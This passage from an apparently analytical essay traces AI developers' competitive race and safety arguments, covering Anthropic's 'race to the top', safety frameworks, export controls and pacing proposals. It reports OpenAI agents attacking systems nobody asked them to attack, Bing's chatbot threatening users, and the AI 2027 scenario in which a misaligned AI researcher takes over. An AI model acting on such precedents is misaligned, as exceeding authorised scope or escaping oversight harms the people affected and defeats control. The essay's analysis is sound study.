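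They thought a single round of the game made the outlook seem too bleak, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can reward care and retaliate against cheating. However, very rapid progress in AI would leave little time for that, and closely matched developers would find it harder to cooperate. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping its side of an agreement.

### Why Anthropic's founders built another laboratory

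Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) explained in its interview with Daniela Amodei.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has explained the departure as a disagreement about how to run such a company. In a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision. He thought people who disagree should leave with colleagues they trust and carry out their own vision, which others will copy if it succeeds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that he had come to believe that the danger of AI depended on the choices of the people building it, so a company that chose well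 could make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise have been. He gave both accounts years after the departure, while running a company that competes with OpenAI.

The fullest early statement of this argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy systems they cannot trust. Anthropic responded by building large models itself. It argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if AI is very dangerous, convincing evidence of that would also have to come from large models.

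Anthropic called the result a difficult trade-off. Safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but researchers who stayed far behind the leading models might learn too little. As a precaution, it said, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. It also planned to commit to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards.

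Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found this unpersuasive. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to go faster, and that the essay didn't explain why they would resist or discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. The second omission is a real gap. The need to study large models is a good argument for a research institute with a lot of computers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's existence would change how OpenAI or Google behaved.

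### How a good practice is supposed to spread

Amodei's explanation is what he calls the race to the top. In remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, he called for companies to compete to build safer systems instead of competing to release products as fast as possible. He has also said that the phrase does not mean rushing to build a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. The mechanism has three steps:

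1. One developer adopts a practice that costs it something, and shows that a company can do this and still succeed.
2. The practice wins the developer staff, customers or a better reputation.
3. Rivals copy it so as not to lose those things.

Once rivals copy it, the developer loses its edge. The same happens in Alexander's multipolar traps, except that in a race to the top everyone ends up with more of what they value.

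Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. He refers to the practice only as "X" and does not name a company that changed its behaviour, so outsiders cannot check his account.

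The recruiting argument is plausible, though, because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to an AI developer and can work almost anywhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the tactic but noted that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which may give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. He thought the effects were usually good anyway.

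In the payoffs above, the mechanism raises b, because a company that is careful alone gains something from it. This works only for precautions that outsiders can see. A recruit can read a published policy or talk to a team of safety researchers, but is less likely to know how many days the company spent testing its last model. A rival that wants the credit can copy the visible precautions and skip expensive ones that outsiders can't see.

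### The case of safety frameworks

The best-known test of the "race to the top" is the spread of safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the remarks that Fortune reported, Amodei said the company wanted to set an example for others.

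| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Anthropic announces that it plans to make commitments of this kind |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make voluntary safety promises to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| October 2023 | Developers publish their safety policies at the British government's request, before its summit at Bletchley Park |
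| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| September 2025 | California passes a law requiring large developers to publish one |

The order of events fits the idea that rivals copied Anthropic. OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's and also ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic had announced its plan four months before the White House promises, so it did not get the idea from them.

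But governments were pressing all of these companies at the same time. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that this pressure could explain why the frameworks resemble each other even if no company copied another. The frameworks also had a common source of ideas in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center. METR had advised Anthropic on its policy and was urging other developers to adopt similar ones.

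Copying and government pressure may overlap as explanations. In a *ChinaTalk* interview (Schneider 2025), Amodei said that when one company looks much more responsible than the others, regulators have a reason to go after the others. The threat of a law can then improve their behaviour even if none is passed. If he is right, Anthropic's example worked partly by showing governments what they could reasonably demand.

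Copying, or advice from the same people, probably explains much of the form of the OpenAI and Google frameworks. Government pressure better explains how widely frameworks spread, since the 16 companies made their promise at a summit that governments organized. The dates provide no evidence for step 2, because they don't show that OpenAI or Google was losing staff or customers for lack of a framework. The nuclear and chemical schemes that Askell and colleagues compared also suggest that a voluntary standard needs government backing.

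Publishing a framework is also easier than keeping its promises, which can mean delaying a profitable model because it failed a test. Amodei said in the same interview that companies differed in how far they complied. They also write their own rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic did so in 2026 when it issued a third version of its policy, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change this version at any time.

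### A lead to spend on safety

Setting an example works best on companies that hire from the same pool, sell to the same customers and obey the same laws as the company setting it, and Chinese developers mostly do not. In their case, Amodei and others argued instead that careful developers need to be far enough ahead to delay without losing their lead.

Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence. According to Aalborg University's notes for students, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about its security. He expected AGI to be able to automate AI research, with hundreds of millions of copies making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. During such a year, a country with a short lead would have far greater capabilities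 than its rivals. Shulman and Armstrong had argued much the same in 2011.

Aschenbrenner concluded that a healthy lead would be "decisive for safety". If the United States and its allies were only two months ahead of China, they would have no time to spare and would almost certainly rush through the most dangerous period. With a lead of about two years, they could use part of that time for extra work on keeping the systems under control. He therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much more closely.

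After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he wrote, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many chips.

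That essay is about who would hold military power, and it doesn't propose using the lead to work on safety. Amodei made that argument a few days later, in the interview with Schneider. He said that if the two countries stayed level, both would rationally keep pushing forward, but if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He admitted this "may be futile".

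He told ChinaTalk that a country can get such a lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back. He favoured export controls because they widen the gap without requiring American companies to hurry, although he expected some acceleration to be necessary too. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, testified to Congress in June 2025 that America had to win the race but also had to deal with the technology's risks (Clark, 2025).

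Amodei's argument resembles Altman's in 2015 that somebody other than Google should build AI first, with the Chinese government in Google's place. But OpenAI's founders wanted to catch up with a leader, whereas Amodei wants the leader to pull further ahead. The founders feared a single owner most of all, and they told the public that many AIs would keep one another in check. Amodei sees more danger in two evenly matched powers than in one dominant alliance, though he also said that the aim was to deny China military dominance and that everyone should share in the medical and economic benefits.

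The 2013 model supports part of the argument. When everyone's capability is public, the most safety a leader can maintain equals its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, so a longer lead allows more safety. But if the lead and the runner-up's enmity both double, that maximum doesn't change. Amodei wrote that a temporary American lead might turn into a lasting one. A Chinese official who believed him would have more to lose by coming second, and so more reason to take risks. Stafford and colleagues found that a trailing competitor in that position may gamble on an unsafe system if it still has a real chance of winning.

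The plan also depends on a two-year lead held by a country, whose companies compete with each other. If Anthropic spent six months on safety and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would fall behind regardless of what China did. Amodei's answer is that one law can bind all the American companies. A country can therefore use its lead for safety only if it passes such a law, and he acknowledged in the same interview that people use fear of China to argue against one.

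### The objection that a careful leader speeds up everyone else

Hoffman argued in 2017 that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by ending its lead. The same objection applies to Anthropic. To influence its rivals, it has to build models that compete with theirs, and every such model gives them a reason to hurry.

Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in November 2026 that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension, has made many mistakes, and has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to do what its mission required. He thinks this record justifies the strategy. He also wrote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front.

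Mowshowitz used that last point against Amodei. If a company can raise standards from second place, he argued, it doesn't need to lead, and Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too, as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices far from adequate for superintelligence, so he thinks the trade is bad for the world. They disagree mainly about whether such practices can work. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, in which case spreading good practice is worth reaching superintelligence somewhat sooner. If even the best current practice would fail, Anthropic's example speeds up development while adding very little safety.

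In the example about Hoffman and DeepMind, the newcomer had an 80% chance of building AI safely and won half the time, but haste cut DeepMind's own chance from 70% to 50%, so the overall chance fell from 70% to 65%. If DeepMind also copied some of the newcomer's precautions, and this raised its chance from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would return to 70%. The newcomer therefore improves the overall chance of a safe AI only if copying recovers more than half of the 20 points DeepMind lost to haste.

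Dubach doubts that copying would keep pace with Anthropic's growth. He argues that the faster Anthropic grows, the more its claim to improve safety depends on rivals imitating it, but rivals have less reason to imitate a company that is taking their revenue and contracts. Amodei's recruitment story suggests the opposite, because rivals copy whatever draws recruits away from them, and a stronger Anthropic attracts more recruits. Both effects could be real, since rivals might copy what helps them hire and ignore anything that would delay a product.

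In the clearest early case of restraint, Anthropic held back Claude in 2022. It lost the chance to release the first widely used chatbot of this kind when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2023 essay, one reader guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another replied that Anthropic could have shown real restraint and still put pressure on OpenAI. The first reader's guess is only a rumour, but it shows how a model could speed up a race before its release. The episode also shows that holding back a model is not enough to slow a race if nobody else has agreed to wait.

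### From setting an example to agreeing on limits

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still described Anthropic's aim as a race to the top, but he also argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

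His plan had three parts. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed legislation that included a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete halt neither possible nor desirable.

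The outside evaluators address the problem Askell and colleagues raised in 2019, that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. The call for laws is also an admission that good examples have not been enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning. He reported that Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to the proposal.

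OpenAI reciprocated in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the disclosure gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

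Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss record "in kind" and wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He said developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

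Askell and colleagues hoped for this kind of exchange, in which one company takes a small risk and the other responds by doing the same. It is a better-documented case of reciprocity than the spread of frameworks, because Pachocki linked his proposal to Amodei's essay and Kaplan said he was responding to Pachocki. But each company gave up only some secrecy, and a company that obeyed a common limit while its rival ignored it would lose far more.

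Anthropic still guarded its lead in other ways. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding research methods may well slow a race, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial position and leaves rivals with less evidence for deciding whether to trust the company.

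## From unnamed teams to named firms: how the accusation became specific, 2022–2025

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues named no competitors. By 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all spoken publicly about how competition could affect safety. Much of this change came in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

In February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a race with Google in remarks printed in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. In March, Alexander (*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, 2023) accused OpenAI of provoking a race, and the Future of Life Institute (*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 2023) accused AI laboratories in general of being in one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May and described its contest with Microsoft. Dan Hendrycks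 and colleagues included a chapter on the "AI race" in their overview of catastrophic AI risks that year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave his own warnings in interviews up to 2025. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (*AI 2027*, 2025) imagined a race between fictional companies.

In the table, a participant is someone working for one of the competitors or setting one up.

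| Year | Text | Competitors | What they sacrifice | Author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Armstrong and colleagues | Unnamed "teams" | Precautions | Outsiders |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Unnamed "projects" | Spending on safety | Outsider |
| 2015 | Altman's and Musk's private emails | Google and a new laboratory | Nothing specific; they fear a monopoly | Participants |
| 2017 | Hoffman's blog post | DeepMind and OpenAI | Time to check for danger | Outsider |
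| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | Unnamed AGI projects | Time for precautions | Participant |
| Feb 2023 | Nadella, in Stratechery | Microsoft and Google | Nothing; he welcomes the race | Participant |
| Feb 2023 | Altman, for OpenAI | Unnamed "AGI efforts" | Safety, at some future point | Participant |
| Mar 2023 | Alexander | OpenAI and the firms it provoked | Years of safety research | Outsider |
| Mar 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "AI labs"; only OpenAI named | Planning and control | Outsider |
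| May 2023 | Hinton's interview | Google and Microsoft | Care over releases | Recent participant |
| 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Nations and companies, including Microsoft | Testing and human control | Outsiders |
| 2023–2025 | Hassabis's interviews | Leading developers and countries | Safety in general | Participant |
| Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* | The fictional OpenBrain and DeepCent | Control of their own AI | Outsiders, one formerly at OpenAI |

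Theorists' warnings about an abstract danger overlapped with concerns about actual companies. Altman and Musk were naming Google in 2015, and Brundage wrote that year that AI was in an arms race. Hoffman named OpenAI and DeepMind in public two years later. These earlier remarks had small audiences, and Hoffman could not point to a precaution that anyone had dropped. By 2023 the competitors had products with release dates, tens of thousands of people were signing a letter about them, and company leaders had begun to describe their own industry as being in a dangerous race.

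### A race that Microsoft wanted

On 7 February 2023, Nadella presented a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. He said that "a race starts today in terms of what you can expect", and that Microsoft would move fast and "have a lot of fun innovating again in search". He told the journalist Joanna Stern that Google dominated search and that he was excited about "a real competitive race". He said that search was the most profitable business on Earth and that Microsoft needed only a few more users, while Google had to keep all its users and its whole margin. In another interview that week, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

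Nadella accused Google of nothing worse than dominance and did not claim that anyone was forcing him to compete. His challenge therefore fits poorly with the prisoner's dilemma or Alexander's multipolar trap, in which all the competitors would prefer that nobody raced. Microsoft expected to gain from the contest even if Google fought back. Nadella later attributed his challenge to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

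Hendrycks and colleagues used the launch as evidence that companies often try to offer the first product instead of the safest. They shortened Nadella's words to "A race starts today... we're going to move fast", which leaves out that he was talking about search. He was promising to improve a product quickly, and the passage doesn't mention AGI or accepting more danger. At the same event, Microsoft spoke at length about its AI principles and compliance teams.

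Their other quotation from Microsoft is better evidence. Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He was recommending that colleagues put off some problems to move faster. Whether that meant sacrificing safety depends on which problems he had in mind. A clumsy menu can wait, but perhaps not a chatbot that threatens to harm users, as Bing's did within weeks of its launch.

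### Why Google stopped waiting

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event and held a search event the day after. Ben Thompson of Stratechery doubted that the timing was a coincidence and wrote that he would have liked to see an actual product. The dates are good evidence that Google hurried its announcement, but they don't show how it tested Bard.

In an interview published by the New York Times on 1 May 2023, Hinton, who had joined Google when it bought his company in 2013, said that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful not to release anything that might do harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, which threatened Google's main business, and Google was now racing to deploy the same kind of system. Hinton thought the competition might be impossible to stop.

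This is close to the 2013 model, in which a careful team takes more risk because a rival has. Hinton was not accusing Google of bad faith, and he later stressed that "Google has acted very responsibly", DW reported. He had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company.

Hinton judged his own career differently, telling the newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", according to Fortune (2023). Miller's small investor reasons the same way, thinking that refusing would change nothing. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary researcher whom an employer could replace in a month, but less so for someone whose ideas thousands of others built on, because somebody else might have taken much longer to find them.

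Hassabis has given another explanation for Google's change. At the TED conference in 2024, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked him about the "Moloch Trap", a phrase Anderson took from a talk by Liv Boeree. Anderson suggested that ChatGPT had pushed Google and Meta into rushing out products they would otherwise have held back. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Hassabis replied that Google already had many large language models, but its researchers had concentrated on flaws such as "hallucinations", in which a model makes things up, and had wanted to fix them before a release. He gave OpenAI credit for discovering, somewhat to its own surprise, that tens of millions of people found such systems useful anyway.

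On this account, Google learned something about its customers and revised its plans, as any company might with or without a close rival. But according to eWeek's *Google's Hassabis*, Hassabis has also said that he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and apply it to problems such as curing cancer, which suggests that the choice was not entirely his. Both explanations can be true. Learning that people liked chatbots gave Google a reason to release one, but it does not explain why the announcement came a day before Microsoft's.

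### Altman's future race and Alexander's present one

Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on OpenAI's website later that February. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day outweigh the benefits of releasing new models, and wrote that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if that happened. He expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced might at some point agree to limit how quickly they increased the computing power used for new models. He also defended capping investors' returns on the grounds that, without a cap, OpenAI might be tempted to chase unlimited profit and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

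Altman named no rival and did not say that OpenAI was trapped. He treated an unsafe race as a future possibility that OpenAI would recognize in time. He argued that releasing weaker systems now gave people and institutions time to adapt. Earlier that month, he had told Stratechery that OpenAI and Microsoft were "crushing the game" on technological progress.

Alexander's reply begins with an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat", and meanwhile keeps selling oil. Alexander thought OpenAI was doing the same with AI, though he did not claim that ChatGPT itself was dangerous. He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", bringing dangerous AI closer and leaving researchers less time to learn how to control it. The forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved its estimate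 for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. That would cut the time left to prepare from about twenty years to eight, although Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

Alexander's complaint differs from the 2013 model, in which a team gives up its own precautions. He accuses OpenAI of using up time that belongs to everyone, much as a fish farm without a filter pollutes the whole lake. A company could test every model thoroughly and still do this.

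Alexander also compared OpenAI's argument for gradual release with its actual releases. In his view, a developer that believed the argument would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its chatbot in February, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months.

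He then tried to reconstruct better reasons for going fast, though he had not asked OpenAI about them. One he called the race argument:

1. Safety researchers will learn more from advanced AI than from today's chatbots, so extra time is worth more later.
2. "The good people" are, say, two years ahead of "the bad people", by whom they usually mean some combination of Mark Zuckerberg and China.
3. They can give up that lead to gain time for safety, but only once.
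4. They should therefore keep going at full speed now and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous.

Another possible reason was that fast research now would use up the easy improvements in algorithms. Later progress would then need enormous computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. A third was that rapid progress might produce a frightening but limited accident early enough for governments to respond.

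Alexander doubted all three. The race argument depends on a lasting lead, but he pointed out that OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind. (He dated DeepMind's lead to 2008, but the company was founded in 2010.) Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to study. All three arguments also depend on companies that raced for years starting to behave responsibly just when their products are most lucrative. The same objection applies to the similar arguments Aschenbrenner and Amodei later made for a national lead over China.

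Alexander had hardened his view of who started the race by 2023. In 2015 he had heard that several teams were already hurrying, and he had not held OpenAI responsible. In 2023 he wrote that people working on AI safety in the early 2010s had above all wanted to avoid a race and let DeepMind proceed slowly, and that Musk had "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI. He thought that after Musk left, the remaining team did almost everything possible to challenge others to race.

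Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that chip makers, large technology companies and university researchers had never agreed to any such plan, and that few of them had heard of the people who had. Another doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than a year. A third thought OpenAI was only keeping up, since nobody else would slow down if it did. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Akash had posted a link to the essay, one commenter blamed the AI safety community for creating the race. These readers agreed that progress was fast but disagreed about how much slower it would have been without OpenAI, which cannot be determined from release dates.

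Alexander ended more gently than he began. He thought OpenAI's promises might mark a change from "safety laggard to safety model" and that other laboratories might follow its example. Amodei called the same hope a race to the top.

### The open letter and the idea that everyone is trapped

The Future of Life Institute's letter, dated 22 March 2023, described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. It called on all of them to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose it if companies could not arrange it quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later passed 31,000.

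The letter's main text named only one developer, OpenAI. The institute quoted Altman's remark, from an OpenAI statement, that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of computing power, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." Otherwise it accused the laboratories as a group. Its phrase "locked in" implied that none of them could leave the race on its own, which explains why the institute asked them all to pause instead of urging one company to set an example.

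The signatories included at least one insider, Musk, who had reportedly been approaching researchers a few weeks earlier about starting a rival to ChatGPT.

A pause at the level of GPT-4 would also have made OpenAI wait while others caught up, so the race might have resumed with a smaller lead. In the 2013 model, when teams know one another's capabilities, a smaller lead leaves the front-runner less room for precautions. The institute wanted developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If they had agreed on such rules, the smaller lead would have mattered less, because nobody could have overtaken a careful developer by ignoring them.

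Hassabis refused to sign. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that only the signatories would have stopped, that nobody could have monitored them, and that a pause would need the whole world to take part, including China. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because if AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a talented amateur might then have the power of a data centre at home. He said the race was "insane right now" but that there was some hope while the leading competitors were few and all knew each other.

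He identifies real weaknesses in the proposal when he asks about monitoring and China, though the institute had at least asked for verification and, if necessary, a government moratorium. His point about home data centres is a poor objection to a six-month pause, since chips improve only slightly in that time. His preference for a small number of competitors is consistent with most of the results of the 2013 model. Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason, because he thought six months was far too short and wanted governments to shut down frontier development.

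Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models, because they were locked in a race to the bottom. This explanation from the best-known critic of the race also gave the companies a defence.

In May 2023, Hassabis and the heads of other major laboratories signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention competition, and company leaders could sign it without saying anything about how they ran their laboratories.

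Hendrycks and colleagues argued more fully that competitors are trapped. They wrote that nations and companies "feel they must" build and deploy AI quickly to survive, even though the result is worse for everybody. They imagine military leaders who see a 10% chance of catastrophe if they build a dangerous AI and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. If building it would prevent defeat, the gamble makes sense to any leader who considers defeat more than about a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. In the 2013 model's terms, leaders don't need extreme enmity to take this gamble, because refraining would almost certainly mean losing the war.

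For companies, they cited three disasters from other industries. Ford found in crash tests that the fuel tank of its Pinto, introduced in 1970, often exploded, but decided that an $11 repair per car was too expensive. A Union Carbide subsidiary cut maintenance and training at its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, because profits were falling, and in 1984 the plant leaked gas that killed thousands of people. Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to compete with Airbus, with too little testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes.

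The Boeing case fits best, because Boeing set its timetable in response to a particular rival's product. In the other two, managers saved money by compromising safety, which a company without close competitors may also want to do. Ford's president said that "safety doesn't sell", suggesting that customers would not pay for precautions. Askell and colleagues had identified a similar problem with AI customers.

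### A participant's warnings

Among the people running the competing companies, Hassabis has the longest record of public statements. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in his field to experimenters who do not realize they are holding dangerous material. Perrigo (2025) recalled that interview in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. After ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war", which Mallaby repeated in Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*. Hassabis evidently meant to win, and has said that he likes nothing better than a commercial battle. But Fortune (2026) also quotes him as caring more about getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity".

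In February 2025 Hassabis said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race, according to a paraphrase in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He was speaking of competition between nations, after the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint statement at a summit in Paris. In April he told *60 Minutes* that he feared a race to the bottom on safety, according to VentureBeat (2025). CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* summarized the same interview more mildly, as a concern that companies competing for dominance might not prioritize safety. He wanted leading developers and countries to coordinate.

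In these interviews Hassabis described the race as a condition of the industry and did not say that any particular company, including Google DeepMind, had lowered its standards. At TED he had said that what was happening was "probably" fine while the technology was young, and that laboratories would need to collaborate more as AGI approached. Altman had said much the same in 2023, so Alexander's question to OpenAI applies to Hassabis too. If care will be necessary later, someone has to explain why competitors would adopt it when the prize is larger and closer.

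In 2026 Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he was worried about a race to the bottom among the top laboratories, and called for regulation quick enough to keep pace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A month later he proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The proposal makes his earlier warnings look less like an excuse, because such a body would restrain Google as well, though Google would lose much less that way than by slowing down alone.

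### OpenBrain and DeepCent

*AI 2027* went back to invented competitors but, unlike the interchangeable teams of 2013, gave them names and nationalities. OpenBrain is an American company whose name recalls OpenAI and Google Brain, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and risked millions of dollars in shares by refusing to promise not to criticize the company, according to Metacast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*.

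In the scenario, OpenBrain uses AI to automate most of its own research, which then advances ten times faster. By late 2027 it has Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is not pursuing the goals they gave it, but DeepCent is only a couple of months behind. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain's leaders and the US government keep using Agent-4 for fear of losing their lead, and a misaligned superintelligence eventually takes over. In the other, they slow down and replace Agent-4 with a system they can understand.

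The story dramatizes the 2013 model. OpenBrain has a small, known lead over a hated rival and cuts back on safety to keep it. Fiction let Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a decision inside a company that outsiders rarely get to document, without accusing any real executive of making it. But the story is not evidence that a real company would decide the same way. The second ending also implies that OpenBrain's leaders have a choice despite the pressure they are under.

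One reader questioned how much the race contributes to the disaster. If every American AI company vanished and DeepCent had a monopoly, DeepCent would probably still try to automate its research and might still build something like Agent-4. Competition explains why OpenBrain ignores a warning, but not why the AI's goals went wrong, which could happen at a company with no rivals.

### Claims that people could check, and an excuse they could use

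Readers could test the claims of 2013 only by checking the assumptions and the algebra. Once writers named firms, readers could also look for records. Nadella's speech, for example, shows that his race was about search. Alexander guessed that OpenAI had given Microsoft a rough draft of GPT-4 and that Microsoft had skipped steps OpenAI would have kept, including some of the later training. He called this "total guesswork", but engineers at either company would know whether it was true. When reports of shortened testing appeared, readers could compare them with what the companies had promised.

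Once critics named firms, the firms' leaders could also reply that they had no choice. At TED, Anderson imagined an executive who has fallen behind and lets an AI rewrite its own code over a weekend, because "we have no choice" and shareholders would otherwise lose a fortune. People who make this excuse may mean different things by it. Hinton's version was that somebody else would have done the work anyway. The open letter implied that a laboratory that stopped alone would be left behind. In the race argument that Alexander reconstructed, worse people would also take its place.

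Hinton's version is weaker the more important the speaker is to the field, so it suits a junior engineer better than the leading company. A company that says it would be left behind has to show that it could not afford the delay, which is easier for a start-up than for Google, with its profits from search. The claim that rivals are worse people depends on the speaker's judgement, and those rivals can believe the same of him. Sutskever and Brockman, for example, suspected Musk of wanting the control over AGI that he feared Hassabis would have.

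Companies may also cite competition for decisions that have several causes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes, but it later dropped that restriction. In 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. Hassabis said no. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that governments needed help, and that anyone could now download capable models for free and use them for anything. The last reason resembles Hinton's excuse, but the first two would apply even if Google had no competitors. Outsiders can confirm that Google dropped the restriction, but they can't tell which of these reasons led it to do so.

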